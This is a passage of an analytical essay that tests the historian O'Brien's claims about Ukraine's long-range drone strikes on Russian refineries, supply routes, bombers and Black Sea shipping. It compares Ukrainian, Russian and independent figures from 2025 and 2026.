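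Most of the published figures for lost capacity come from Ukraine. On 16 June its General Staff claimed a 30 per cent reduction (Institute for the Study of War, *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 16, 2026*). By 5 October the defence ministry was claiming more than 51 per cent (Stanovych, 2026, *Ukraine says its strikes have knocked out more than 51%*), and it had tripled its production and purchases of long-range drones that year. In mid-November Zelensky said 55 per cent (Lucas, 2026, *Ukraine War, Day 1,726*).

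Independent estimates were lower at first. Murdoch (2026), summarising a Reuters report of 10 November, counts nine disrupted refineries, which held about 30 per cent of national capacity. Eight days later Reuters, citing two industry sources, reported in *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say* (published in The Jerusalem Post) that drones had disrupted or halted 15 of 35 major refineries. Russia's refining had fallen from more than 700,000 tonnes of crude a day at the end of October to about 400,000 tonnes, or 3 million barrels.

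The refineries affected had 54 per cent of Russia's nominal capacity, very close to Zelensky's figure. But a damaged refinery may keep working at a lower rate, and Russian refineries were not running at full capacity before the attacks. Ukrainian military intelligence went further and claimed that output itself had fallen by 55.4 per cent since January, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing*. If output was about 3 million barrels a day after that fall, it must have been about 6.7 million in January. The claim is probably too high, because that is almost the industry's entire nominal capacity.

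The Reuters sources also said that average processing in November was still only 5 to 10 per cent below the September and October levels, because the damage had built up gradually. By the end of the month the fall was larger. The analytics firm Kpler estimated that processing averaged 3.2 million barrels a day in November, down 24 per cent from 4.2 million in October, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*. The two estimates are fairly consistent. If refineries averaged 500,000 tonnes a day up to the Reuters report and 400,000 afterwards, the monthly average would be about 3.35 million barrels a day.

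Kpler's analyst said Russia had last refined so little in 1998–99. For most of November, petrol production and supply were about a third lower than in the same period of 2023, and diesel production was more than 35 per cent lower. Before the invasion Russia was the world's second-largest exporter of diesel. It still exported some in November, but in October and November it also imported more than in any similar period since at least 2006. Seaborne imports of all motor fuels were still small, at about 106,000 barrels a day.

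Russian drivers had faced fuel shortages much earlier. In September 2025 the shortages were worst in the Far East, and O'Brien predicted that they would spread towards Moscow and St Petersburg as refining capacity fell. In early July 2026, in an update that Asia Times republished, he described queues for petrol all over Russia.

### Exports, repairs and Putin's demands

A country that cannot refine its crude oil into fuel can still sell it abroad. In his July update, O'Brien blurs the distinction between refining oil and producing it. He writes that between 33 and 43 per cent of Russian "oil production" was offline and foresees a "compounding spiral" of falling oil revenue. But the Ukrainian General Staff had put crude production at about 9 million barrels a day in mid-June. If that figure reflected a loss of a third, Russia would previously have pumped more than 13 million, which it has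 never done. The percentages make sense only as estimates of lost refining.

Russia has little besides this money to pay for the war. In the same update O'Brien recommends a report by the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, which judged Russia's economic policy unsustainable. The budget deficit for the first quarter of 2026 had exceeded the target for the full year. But the Kiel economists also concluded that what happened next would depend on revenue from raw material exports, and that revenue was strong in June. O'Brien reports that India bought record amounts of Russian oil that month. He estimates that America's war with Iran, which began earlier in the year, had earned Russia an extra $15 billion by May and "forestalled a crisis, for now".

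O'Brien replies that Ukraine can attack the exports too. He dismisses American sanctions as too weak to deter India or China, so he thinks the long-range strikes, and Russia's ability to counter them, will determine whether Putin can keep paying for the war. His list of attacks for the week includes strikes on the St Petersburg oil terminal and the Baltic port of Vysotsk, which Russian governors confirmed. Reuters reported that strikes on ports had restricted Russia's export capacity by November. This is a better answer than the refinery figures, although relying on it means accepting that burning refineries would not be enough to bankrupt Russia.

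Critics also point out that refineries can be repaired, as happened in October 2026. President Trump announced a ceasefire on energy targets on 11 October. Neither side acknowledged agreeing to it, but Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks and the refineries made repairs. By the end of the month they were processing over 700,000 tonnes a day, well above the month's average. Near-daily attacks then reduced the amount processed by more than two-fifths in twenty days.

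O'Brien anticipated this problem in September 2025, when he argued that repeat strikes mattered more than spectacular ones. Ukraine has also tried to slow repairs. In *We don't need to hit the entire plant*, Vivdych (2026) describes attacks on parts that Russia struggles to replace because of sanctions. More than half of the 54 strikes that *The Washington Post* examined appeared to have damaged the units where refining starts. The Irish Times reported in July that damage from some strikes was still visible from space months later (*How Vladimir Putin's refinery dream became a target for Ukraine*, 2026).

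Both the critics and O'Brien are right about repairs, so the campaign depends on whether Ukraine can build enough drones to damage refineries and airbases faster than Russia can repair them. This is attrition of the kind O'Brien described in 2015. In July 2026 he thought Russia could not escape it. He wrote that small drones might become obsolete within weeks, but that long-range weapons and the defences against them take years to develop. He saw no sign of a better Russian interceptor or a large increase in air-defence production. His judgement has held up so far, as refining was still falling five months later.

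There is less evidence of political results. The Associated Press saw no sign in August 2026 that the strikes were pushing Putin toward an agreement, and in mid-November Lucas's website still reported that the Kremlin maintained its maximum demands. In an NPR interview on 27 June, transcribed in WHYY's *A historian analyzes whether Ukraine has a localized advantage*, O'Brien said the strikes had destroyed Putin's promise to Muscovites that the war would not affect their lives. He thought Putin's inner circle must be uncomfortable, but said a popular uprising was "a lot to ask for".

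O'Brien told Krugman that British bombing of German cities did not seem to have broken morale, and that Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities would probably fail for the same reason, so it would be inconsistent for him to expect petrol queues to break Russian morale. His argument depends on the strikes weakening the army itself, but an army can claim fuel before civilians do. The evidence from the refineries shows a severe civilian shortage and pressure on the state's finances, but not yet Russian units halted for lack of fuel.

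### Supply routes and Crimea

The connection with the army is easier to see in medium-range strikes, which hit closer to the front. O'Brien defines these strikes by purpose as much as distance. His example is a supply convoy burning on the M-14 highway to Mariupol. In the terms of his 2015 book, refinery strikes cause losses before or during production, while convoy strikes cause them during deployment.

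Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014, became the main test. In *Can Ukraine Isolate Crimea?*, on 14 June 2026, O'Brien explained that Russia still had only two overland approaches, the Kerch road and rail bridge from Russia and a few crossings from occupied Ukraine in the north. Ukraine had already made supply by sea or air difficult. On 7 June its drones hit the Chonhar road bridge, the main northern crossing, cratering the central span. The Russians stopped traffic and laid a pontoon bridge.

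Two days later a second wave put the crossing out of use, and Russian military bloggers thought repairs might take a month. Attacks near Henichesk closed the alternative route to the east, so military traffic had to detour through Armiansk in the west. The first strike used a new drone, the Behemoth, with a combined high-explosive and thermobaric warhead. O'Brien notes that a drone flying a shorter distance needs less fuel and can carry a heavier warhead. This partly answers the CNAS complaint that drones carry too little explosive to do lasting damage, but only for closer targets.

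The Economist (2026) reported on 16 July that Ukraine had attacked Crimea 692 times since 2022, with a fifth of those attacks since the start of June. That is roughly three a day since June began. The Kerch bridge had become too dangerous for fuel deliveries, and heavy lorries could not use it. Ukraine was also attacking the northern crossings, which left Russia few ways to bring in fuel. The Institute for the Study of War said that fuel shortages had spread across occupied Ukraine since March, and attributed them to strikes on both refineries and logistics.

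O'Brien told NPR that Ukraine was isolating Crimea and that much of the population was trying to leave. In *State of emergency in Crimea as Ukraine focuses pressure*, academics writing for The Conversation were more cautious. They thought it too soon to say that the war had turned, though June 2026 might later look decisive unless Russia found a stronger response.

A CSIS report, quoted in Axios' *Ukraine proves it can hit Russia almost anywhere* (2026), called the year's strikes on Russian logistics "classic air interdiction, though with drones". Interdiction means attacking troops and supplies on their way to the front, which air forces have done since the world wars. O'Brien, a research associate of CSIS, would probably agree, since he has compared the strikes with older air campaigns himself. Drones now allow a country without a large air force to do this. Ukraine has a handful of F-16s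 and no bomber fleet, but it is cutting supply routes far behind Russian lines, even though Russia's air force is much larger.

### Operation Spiderweb

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, carried out the country's most famous drone attack on 1 June 2025, after about eighteen months of planning. It used lorries to bring small FPV drones close to Russian bomber bases, so the drones needed only a short range. They took off from compartments in the tops of the trailers. The targets included Belaya in Siberia and Olenya in the Arctic, as well as Dyagilevo and Ivanovo, which are nearer Moscow.

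Zelensky said Ukraine used 117 drones and knocked out over 30 per cent of the bombers that could attack Ukrainian cities, according to CSIS's *Relative Superiority in the Drone Age*. OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025) reports that the SBU put the number of aircraft hit at 41, which would mean Ukraine used about 2.9 drones per aircraft.

Later counts were much lower. In *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, Liang (2025) drew on foreign officials and analysts of satellite images and video to conclude that the raid had probably destroyed seven Tu-95MS and four Tu-22M3 bombers, plus one An-12 cargo aircraft. That makes 10.6 drones per bomber, or just under ten per aircraft if the An-12 is included. American officials thought Russia had lost around ten aircraft. According to The Insider, some open-source analysts put the number of bombers as high as 20,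 or about six drones for each.

The highest and lowest figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a drone can hit an aircraft without destroying it. The ten-to-one ratio also counts the drones used at all four bases, although losses were confirmed at only two. Even so, the figures differ widely. The Federation of American Scientists had estimated in May that Russia had 52 Tu-95MS bombers in service, so the loss of seven would be about 13 per cent of that type, compared with Zelensky's figure of 30 per cent of the fleet.

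O'Brien judges a loss by how long it takes to replace, and by that measure even the smaller figure is serious. The surviving Tu-95MS aircraft probably date from the mid-1980s, and Russia no longer builds them. Like the carriers Japan lost at Midway, the bombers are hard to replace. According to the Institute for the Study of War, a NATO official told the Russian opposition outlet Meduza that Russia had used the destroyed aircraft to launch more than 3,000 cruise missiles at Ukraine.

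The raid did not stop the bombardment, however. One official expected Russia to fire fewer cruise missiles and rely more on drones and ballistic missiles. In July 2026 O'Brien did report a record 28 ballistic missiles in a single attack on Kyiv, but he attributed the change to Ukraine's shortage of Patriot interceptors. Stickney reports in *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ Drone Offensive Shatters Russian Air Superiority, Forces Aircraft Relocation* that Russia moved many of its bombers to other bases and sped up construction of hardened shelters. The article comes from an aviation website that is a weak source, but a year after the raid CEPA's *One Year On, Ukraine’s Airfield Blitz Still Echoes* also judged Russia better prepared.

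O'Brien wrote about the raid that June in *The Ukrainians Ushered in a New Era of Warfare*, an article in The Atlantic. He was struck by the raid's accuracy, since the drones seemed to have hit aircraft at their most vulnerable points, and by signs that some drones might have flown preprogrammed courses without a pilot. He also wrote that the raid showed what Ukrainians could do "when Western leaders aren't pressuring them to hold back."

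Other analysts doubted that the raid could serve as a model for air power. CSIS compares it with the commando operations studied by the American admiral William McRaven, in which a small force gains a brief advantage over a much larger one. CEPA, a Washington think tank, thinks the operation would be hard to repeat because it took so much manpower, planning and spycraft, though smaller attacks would be easier. It warns Western militaries that they face the same threat. The day after the raid, General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, wondered aloud what America would do if someone attacked it in this way.

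O'Brien's later writing is closer to the sceptics' view than the *Atlantic* headline might suggest. In August 2025 he listed Spiderweb among Ukraine's successful individual strikes, and in September he praised the refinery campaign because it went beyond "spectacular missions". By that standard, Spiderweb was a brilliant operation but no substitute for a campaign. Even at ten drones for each aircraft, the drones were probably a small part of the raid's cost, but it also took eighteen months of secret preparation, which Ukraine could not repeat on a large scale.

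O'Brien has continued to criticize Western restraint. He told Krugman that the Biden administration had not wanted to threaten Putin too much, and he argued in September 2025 that Ukraine's supporters had been wrong for years not to help it strike Russia. Restraint probably did delay Ukraine, but it was not the only cause. The SBU must have begun planning Spiderweb around the end of 2023, while Biden was still in office, and O'Brien himself wrote in July 2026 that the long-range campaign had taken almost three years to develop. Chatham House reports that Western governments also helped Ukraine choose and locate targets for its 2025 strikes on Russian energy.

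## Naval drones in the Black Sea

### How Ukraine pushed the fleet back

Ukraine's navy almost ceased to exist within days of the invasion. Ukraine scuttled its only frigate at Mykolaiv as Russian troops approached, and Russian aircraft sank a patrol ship on 3 March 2022. Russian warships sailed off Odesa under little threat. But by July 2024, Ukraine's navy chief, Oleksiy Neizhpapa, was claiming in an interview published by Japan Today that 27 Russian naval vessels had been destroyed or damaged.

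Ukraine first attacked the Black Sea Fleet with missiles. In April 2022, two Ukrainian Neptunes fired from the shore sank the fleet's flagship, the cruiser *Moskva*. Neptunes and Western-supplied Harpoons then drove Russian ships away from the coast around Odesa. But land-based missiles had limited range, as the naval analyst H I Sutton explains in RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine's Success in the Black Sea*, so Ukraine needed uncrewed boats to threaten ships further south and east.

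Ukraine's naval drones are boats small enough to assemble in a garage. Each has a camera, a satellite link and a warhead in the bow, and a person steers it remotely all the way to the target. In October 2022 several broke into Sevastopol harbour, the Russian fleet's main base in Crimea. The following summer one crippled a landing ship outside Novorossiysk, on the far side of the Black Sea. Others later sank or destroyed a second landing ship, a missile corvette, a patrol ship and a minesweeper. Some drones laid mines, and Neizhpapa attributed five of the 27 vessels in his count to those mines.

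A combination of weapons made Sevastopol unusable. Naval drones threatened ships entering and leaving the port, while Storm Shadow and ATACMS missiles threatened them at their berths. O'Brien (2025) noted in *A 'Trump Class' Folly on the High Seas*, published in The Atlantic, that flying drones also attacked naval bases and supplies. Russia moved nearly all its major ships to Novorossiysk and cut back its patrols.

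The American naval analysts Caverley and Petersen (2025), in *Tactical Fruit Flies and a Strategic Petri Dish*, argue that Ukraine's success depended fundamentally on the shore-based missiles, which ruled out a landing at Odesa and cleared the waters from which the drones set out. Sutton gives the drones more credit, but the two accounts are compatible because missiles won back the west of the sea while naval drones made the rest dangerous.

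### Whether crewed ships could have done it

Sutton thinks only unmanned boats could have put the Russian fleet at risk across the whole sea. One alternative he considers is the two modern corvettes Turkey was building for Ukraine. If they had arrived, they would have faced missiles from ships, aircraft, submarines and the shore, and they would have been easy targets in port.

Small crewed boats would have needed fuel for the journey home and room for the crew to rest, making them bigger and easier to detect. A naval drone does not come back, so it can go twice as far on the same fuel. Submarines were the most promising option, but Turkey had closed the Bosporus to both sides' warships, and the crews would have needed many months of training.

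RUSI estimated that Ukraine was losing about ten naval drones for every kill. Caverley and Petersen put the price of a drone at $220,000 to $280,000, so a kill cost roughly $2.2 million to $2.8 million, which is very little for a warship. No navy could have asked ten crews to accept those odds. Sutton's case is convincing for a country that began with almost nothing and was short of time, but it is less useful for deciding what a country with a working fleet should build.

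### The submarine at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025 the SBU announced that an underwater drone called Sub Sea Baby had hit a Russian submarine in port at Novorossiysk. The target was the *Kolpino*, an improved Kilo-class diesel-electric boat.

On 21 December, O'Brien led his newsletter, *Weekend Update #164*, with the attack, under the heading "Ukraine Is Winning The War At Sea". He called it a technological milestone and one of the most important stories of the week, while on land the Russian army had lost a few thousand more soldiers "taking empty fields".

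The ranking fits his usual test of how long a loss takes to replace. Russia recruits new soldiers every month, but it cannot easily bring another submarine into the Black Sea. Janes, the defence publisher, quotes a Ukrainian navy spokesman who said the closed straits had shut out two boats of the same type since 2022. Of the four in the Black Sea, Russia had lost one in August 2024, and losing the *Kolpino* would leave two.

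Submarines are also hard to attack anywhere but in port. Sidharth Kaushal, a sea-power specialist at RUSI, made this point in The i Paper's *How Ukrainian undersea drones blew up a Russian submarine* (2025), though he qualified his remarks with an "if" because the damage was still uncertain. The Kilos mattered to Ukraine because they fired cruise missiles at its cities. RUSI's *Tackling the Underwater Threat* had also warned that Russia might use them against merchant ships once its surface fleet could no longer enforce a blockade.

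Russia's Black Sea Fleet denied any damage to its ships or submarines. *Ukraine claims successful UUV strike on Russian Kilo-class submarine* (Plunkett and Barton, 2025) describes SBU footage of an explosion with the submarine just to the left of it. The footage is good evidence that a weapon got through the harbour defences, but it does not show the state of the hull. *Ukraine's Underwater Drone Cripples a Russian Submarine* (2025) reports that about a week later the British Ministry of Defence judged that the submarine had probably suffered significant damage and could not sail by itself or deploy.

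O'Brien's description, "seriously damaged", is therefore probably right. His comparison with the land war is more doubtful because it treats several thousand casualties as the lesser loss. Harrison had already objected to that way of counting in the 2015 book.

### Denial and control

Sea control goes further than sea denial because a navy that has it can also use the area for its own purposes, such as trade or landing troops, and keep the enemy from interfering. Russia controlled most of the Black Sea in early 2022. By 2024 it had lost that control, but Ukraine had not gained it.

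Caverley and Petersen called the result mutual denial. Each side could hurt the other's shipping, but both mostly refrained. Ukrainian trade still grew, partly because the Russian surface fleet had withdrawn and partly because Ukraine helped pay for ship insurance. The trade also depended on Russian restraint, since Russia still had missiles and submarines that could reach merchant ships. They wrote that researchers urgently needed to find out whether this truce reflected a lack of means or a lack of will.

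They also doubted that Russia had lost as much as the sinkings suggested, because it could still fire missiles at Ukrainian cities from a safe distance and protect the Kerch bridge. They thought this may have been the main reason Russia stopped risking surface ships.

In December 2025 it was fair to say that Ukraine was "winning" if that meant the contest between the fleets. Ukraine had ended Russia's control of the sea, and its own cargo ships were sailing. But they sailed partly because Russia let them, and that restraint was already weakening. In late November Ukrainian Sea Baby naval drones had badly damaged two tankers off the Turkish coast, both thought to belong to the "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil in defiance of sanctions. After a further attack off Senegal, O'Brien wrote in *Ukraine Opens Up A New War At Sea* that the war at sea was poised to expand significantly if Ukraine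 wished.

### The attacks on shipping in 2026

Ukraine expanded its attacks on 6 July 2026, when it began a campaign against Russian shipping in the Sea of Azov, the shallow gulf north-east of Crimea. It claimed to have struck 35 ships in the first four days, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Raises Tanker Tally to 35 Struck in 96 Hours*, and 116 by 14 July. OSW (2026) reported that most were small flat-bottomed tankers that took fuel to Crimea and to export terminals on the Black Sea. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, claimed another 67 between 15 and 20 July, bringing the total claimed to 183.

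Flying drones carried out much of Ukraine's attacks on Russian ships. Caverley and Petersen had expected the Sea of Azov to be very difficult for naval drones, because Russia holds the whole coast and the boats would have to pass under the defended Kerch bridge. Ukraine flew drones over the defences instead. Karazy and Peleschuk (2026), in *From steppe to sea, a Ukrainian drone unit hunts Russian ships*, describe drone units working from the steppe, far behind the front line. According to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Damages 90 Russian Ships in One Week*, the ships seemed to have no meaningful air defence, so slow drones could watch them, choose a target and line up the final approach.

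Brovdi's figures come from one side and count ships hit. A ship that is hit may sink, reach port damaged or sail again after repairs. Of the four ferries he said Ukraine had knocked out at Kerch, only two were completely out of action. Axe (2026), in *Russia And Ukraine Are Wiping Out Each Other's Shipping*, put the July total at about 200 and compared the campaign with Germany's unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917. The policy may be similar, but German submarines sank millions of tons of shipping, and nobody has shown that Ukraine's drones sank more than a small share of the ships they hit.

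The damage was still enough to stop the traffic. According to The Economist's *Russia is losing its grip on Crimea* (2026), Russia suspended shipping through the Sea of Azov on 13 July, closing a route that handles a quarter of its grain exports. Two days later, Semafor's *Ukraine strikes Russian vessels in key maritime corridor* (2026) reported that traffic through the Kerch Strait had slowed to a trickle. Brovdi claimed that the Kerch ferry crossing had lost 75 per cent of its capacity, according to OSW's report of 21 July (2026). Interdicting a sea lane does not require a navy, according to a RUSI analyst quoted in The Telegraph's *Ukraine turns Sea of Azov into graveyard for Russian ships* (2026).

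Russia was attacking ships too. Schuler (2026) reports in *Ukraine Says Russia Hit 52 Civilian Ships in Six Weeks* that Ukraine's infrastructure ministry counted 52 civilian vessels attacked in July and the first half of August. Three cruise missiles hit one of them, the Turkish-owned *Golden Leo*, on 19 July as it left port with a cargo of corn. Nine crew members and a Ukrainian pilot died, and the ship sank eight days later.

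The cost of shipping crude oil from the Black Sea to the Mediterranean reached a record in August (Bloomberg, *Black Sea Oil Tanker Rates Surge to Record on Drones Barrage*, 2026).

By the autumn the attacks had spread to the coasts of two NATO members. Reuters' *War Widens in the Black Sea in a Test of NATO Red Lines* (2026) counts nine ships hit in October in or near Romanian and Bulgarian waters, many of them close to a canal that Ukraine uses for exports. By the middle of the month two people were dead and at least 25 missing, according to PBS News' *Drone strikes in the Black Sea raise fears of Russian escalation* (2026). On 28 October naval drones sank the container ship *Contship Jet* off Bulgaria as it sailed from Israel to Romania. Russia denies targeting Ukraine's neighbours with drones, but the military analysts Reuters consulted had little doubt that Russia was responsible. A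 security firm thought a drone filmed in the last attack resembled a Russian model.

That sinking removes one of the advantages Caverley and Petersen had listed for Ukraine, Russia's lack of urgency in copying Ukraine's naval drones. It also partly answers their question about the truce. Russia had been able to attack merchant ships all along, but it became willing to do so in 2026.

Ukraine is more exposed than Russia in this kind of war. Its ports handle almost all its grain exports, as Lister and Kourdi (2026) point out in *Russian drone attacks turn the Black Sea into the world's deadliest waterway*, while the Sea of Azov carries only a quarter of Russia's. Bociurkiw (2026), who watched Odesa's central port almost daily, writes in *The World's Most Dangerous Waterway Is in Europe* that by 26 October he had seen only one commercial ship move in three weeks. Odesa's central port is one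 of several harbours, so his count does not measure the whole trade. But Ukraine plainly lacks sea control off its own coast, and O'Brien's word "winning" is harder to defend for late 2026 than when he used it.

Ukraine's denial of the Sea of Azov is incomplete as well. BlackSeaNews' *У Ростовській області дрони дісталися порту Азов і пошкодили два судна* cites the regional governor as saying that drones damaged two commercial ships at anchor off the port of Azov on 2 December. At least some shipping was therefore continuing despite the ongoing attacks.

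### Other seas and other navies

In his December 2025 Atlantic article, a response to President Trump's plan for a new class of battleships, O'Brien concluded from the Black Sea fighting that power at sea was passing from ships to the weapons that attack them. Germany's submarine campaigns failed in both world wars because the Allies organised convoys and developed sonar, radar and long-range aircraft. He thinks such a campaign is far more likely to succeed now because the attacking weapons are cheap and stopping them all is expensive. He wrote that China need only work out how many missiles and drones an American carrier group can intercept at once, and then fire more.

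Caverley and Petersen compare Ukraine's drones to laboratory fruit flies, which breed fast, die young and do not thrive outside the lab. The Black Sea suits the drones because it is small and fairly calm, Ukraine holds part of the coast, and Turkey keeps Russian reinforcements out. Starlink works at sea, and early in the war Ukraine destroyed much of Russia's ability to monitor the sea.

In the Pacific, a drone would need more range, tougher machinery and better protection against jamming. The analysts expect such drones to grow until they resemble either ships or missiles, and to cost as much. They cite Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when some of the missiles got through and none of the 170 drones did. War on the Rocks adds that an army can make up for losses by buying thousands of cheap replacements, but a navy with large crewed ships has to keep them afloat.

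O'Brien disagrees with Caverley and Petersen mainly about how much cheap drones add to the threat to navies. His warning covers missiles and submarines as well as drones, and they regard missiles as the main danger to the US Navy. They advise the Navy to study the Russian side of the Black Sea war because its position is more like that of Russia's beleaguered fleet than Ukraine's.

A recent attack gives O'Brien some support. On 22 November 2026 Ukrainian naval drones struck the *Merkury*, a Russian corvette commissioned in 2023, off the coast of Libya. O'Brien (2026) says in *Weekend Update #213* that it sank, and the picture he reproduces shows most of the hull under water. Zelensky said that Ukraine used seven drones in the operation, which also hit a merchant ship. At the earlier prices, seven would cost less than $2 million, although drones built for the open Mediterranean may well cost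 more. The attack shows that naval drones can sink a modern warship outside the Black Sea. But it was a single raid, like Operation Spiderweb, and does not show that Ukraine could keep up a campaign so far from home or that the drones would get past an American escort.

In the same post, O'Brien calls Russian oil shipments on the high seas a legitimate target. He thinks that halving them would devastate Russia's income, and that Russia has too few warships to protect tankers in convoys. Yet he writes that Ukraine "has mostly held back". This is hard to reconcile with the roughly 200 ships struck in July, unless he means only the oceans beyond the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov. O'Brien does not appear to have commented on the July campaign in the Sea of Azov.

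O'Brien complains that European governments want to limit what Ukraine attacks without giving it the aid it needs. Their caution has some basis. A commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, judges attacks on tankers often lawful but warns that they could damage the world economy and widen the war. Ukraine also had its own reason for restraint, to protect the ships sailing to Odesa, but that reason is much weaker now that Russia is attacking those ships anyway.
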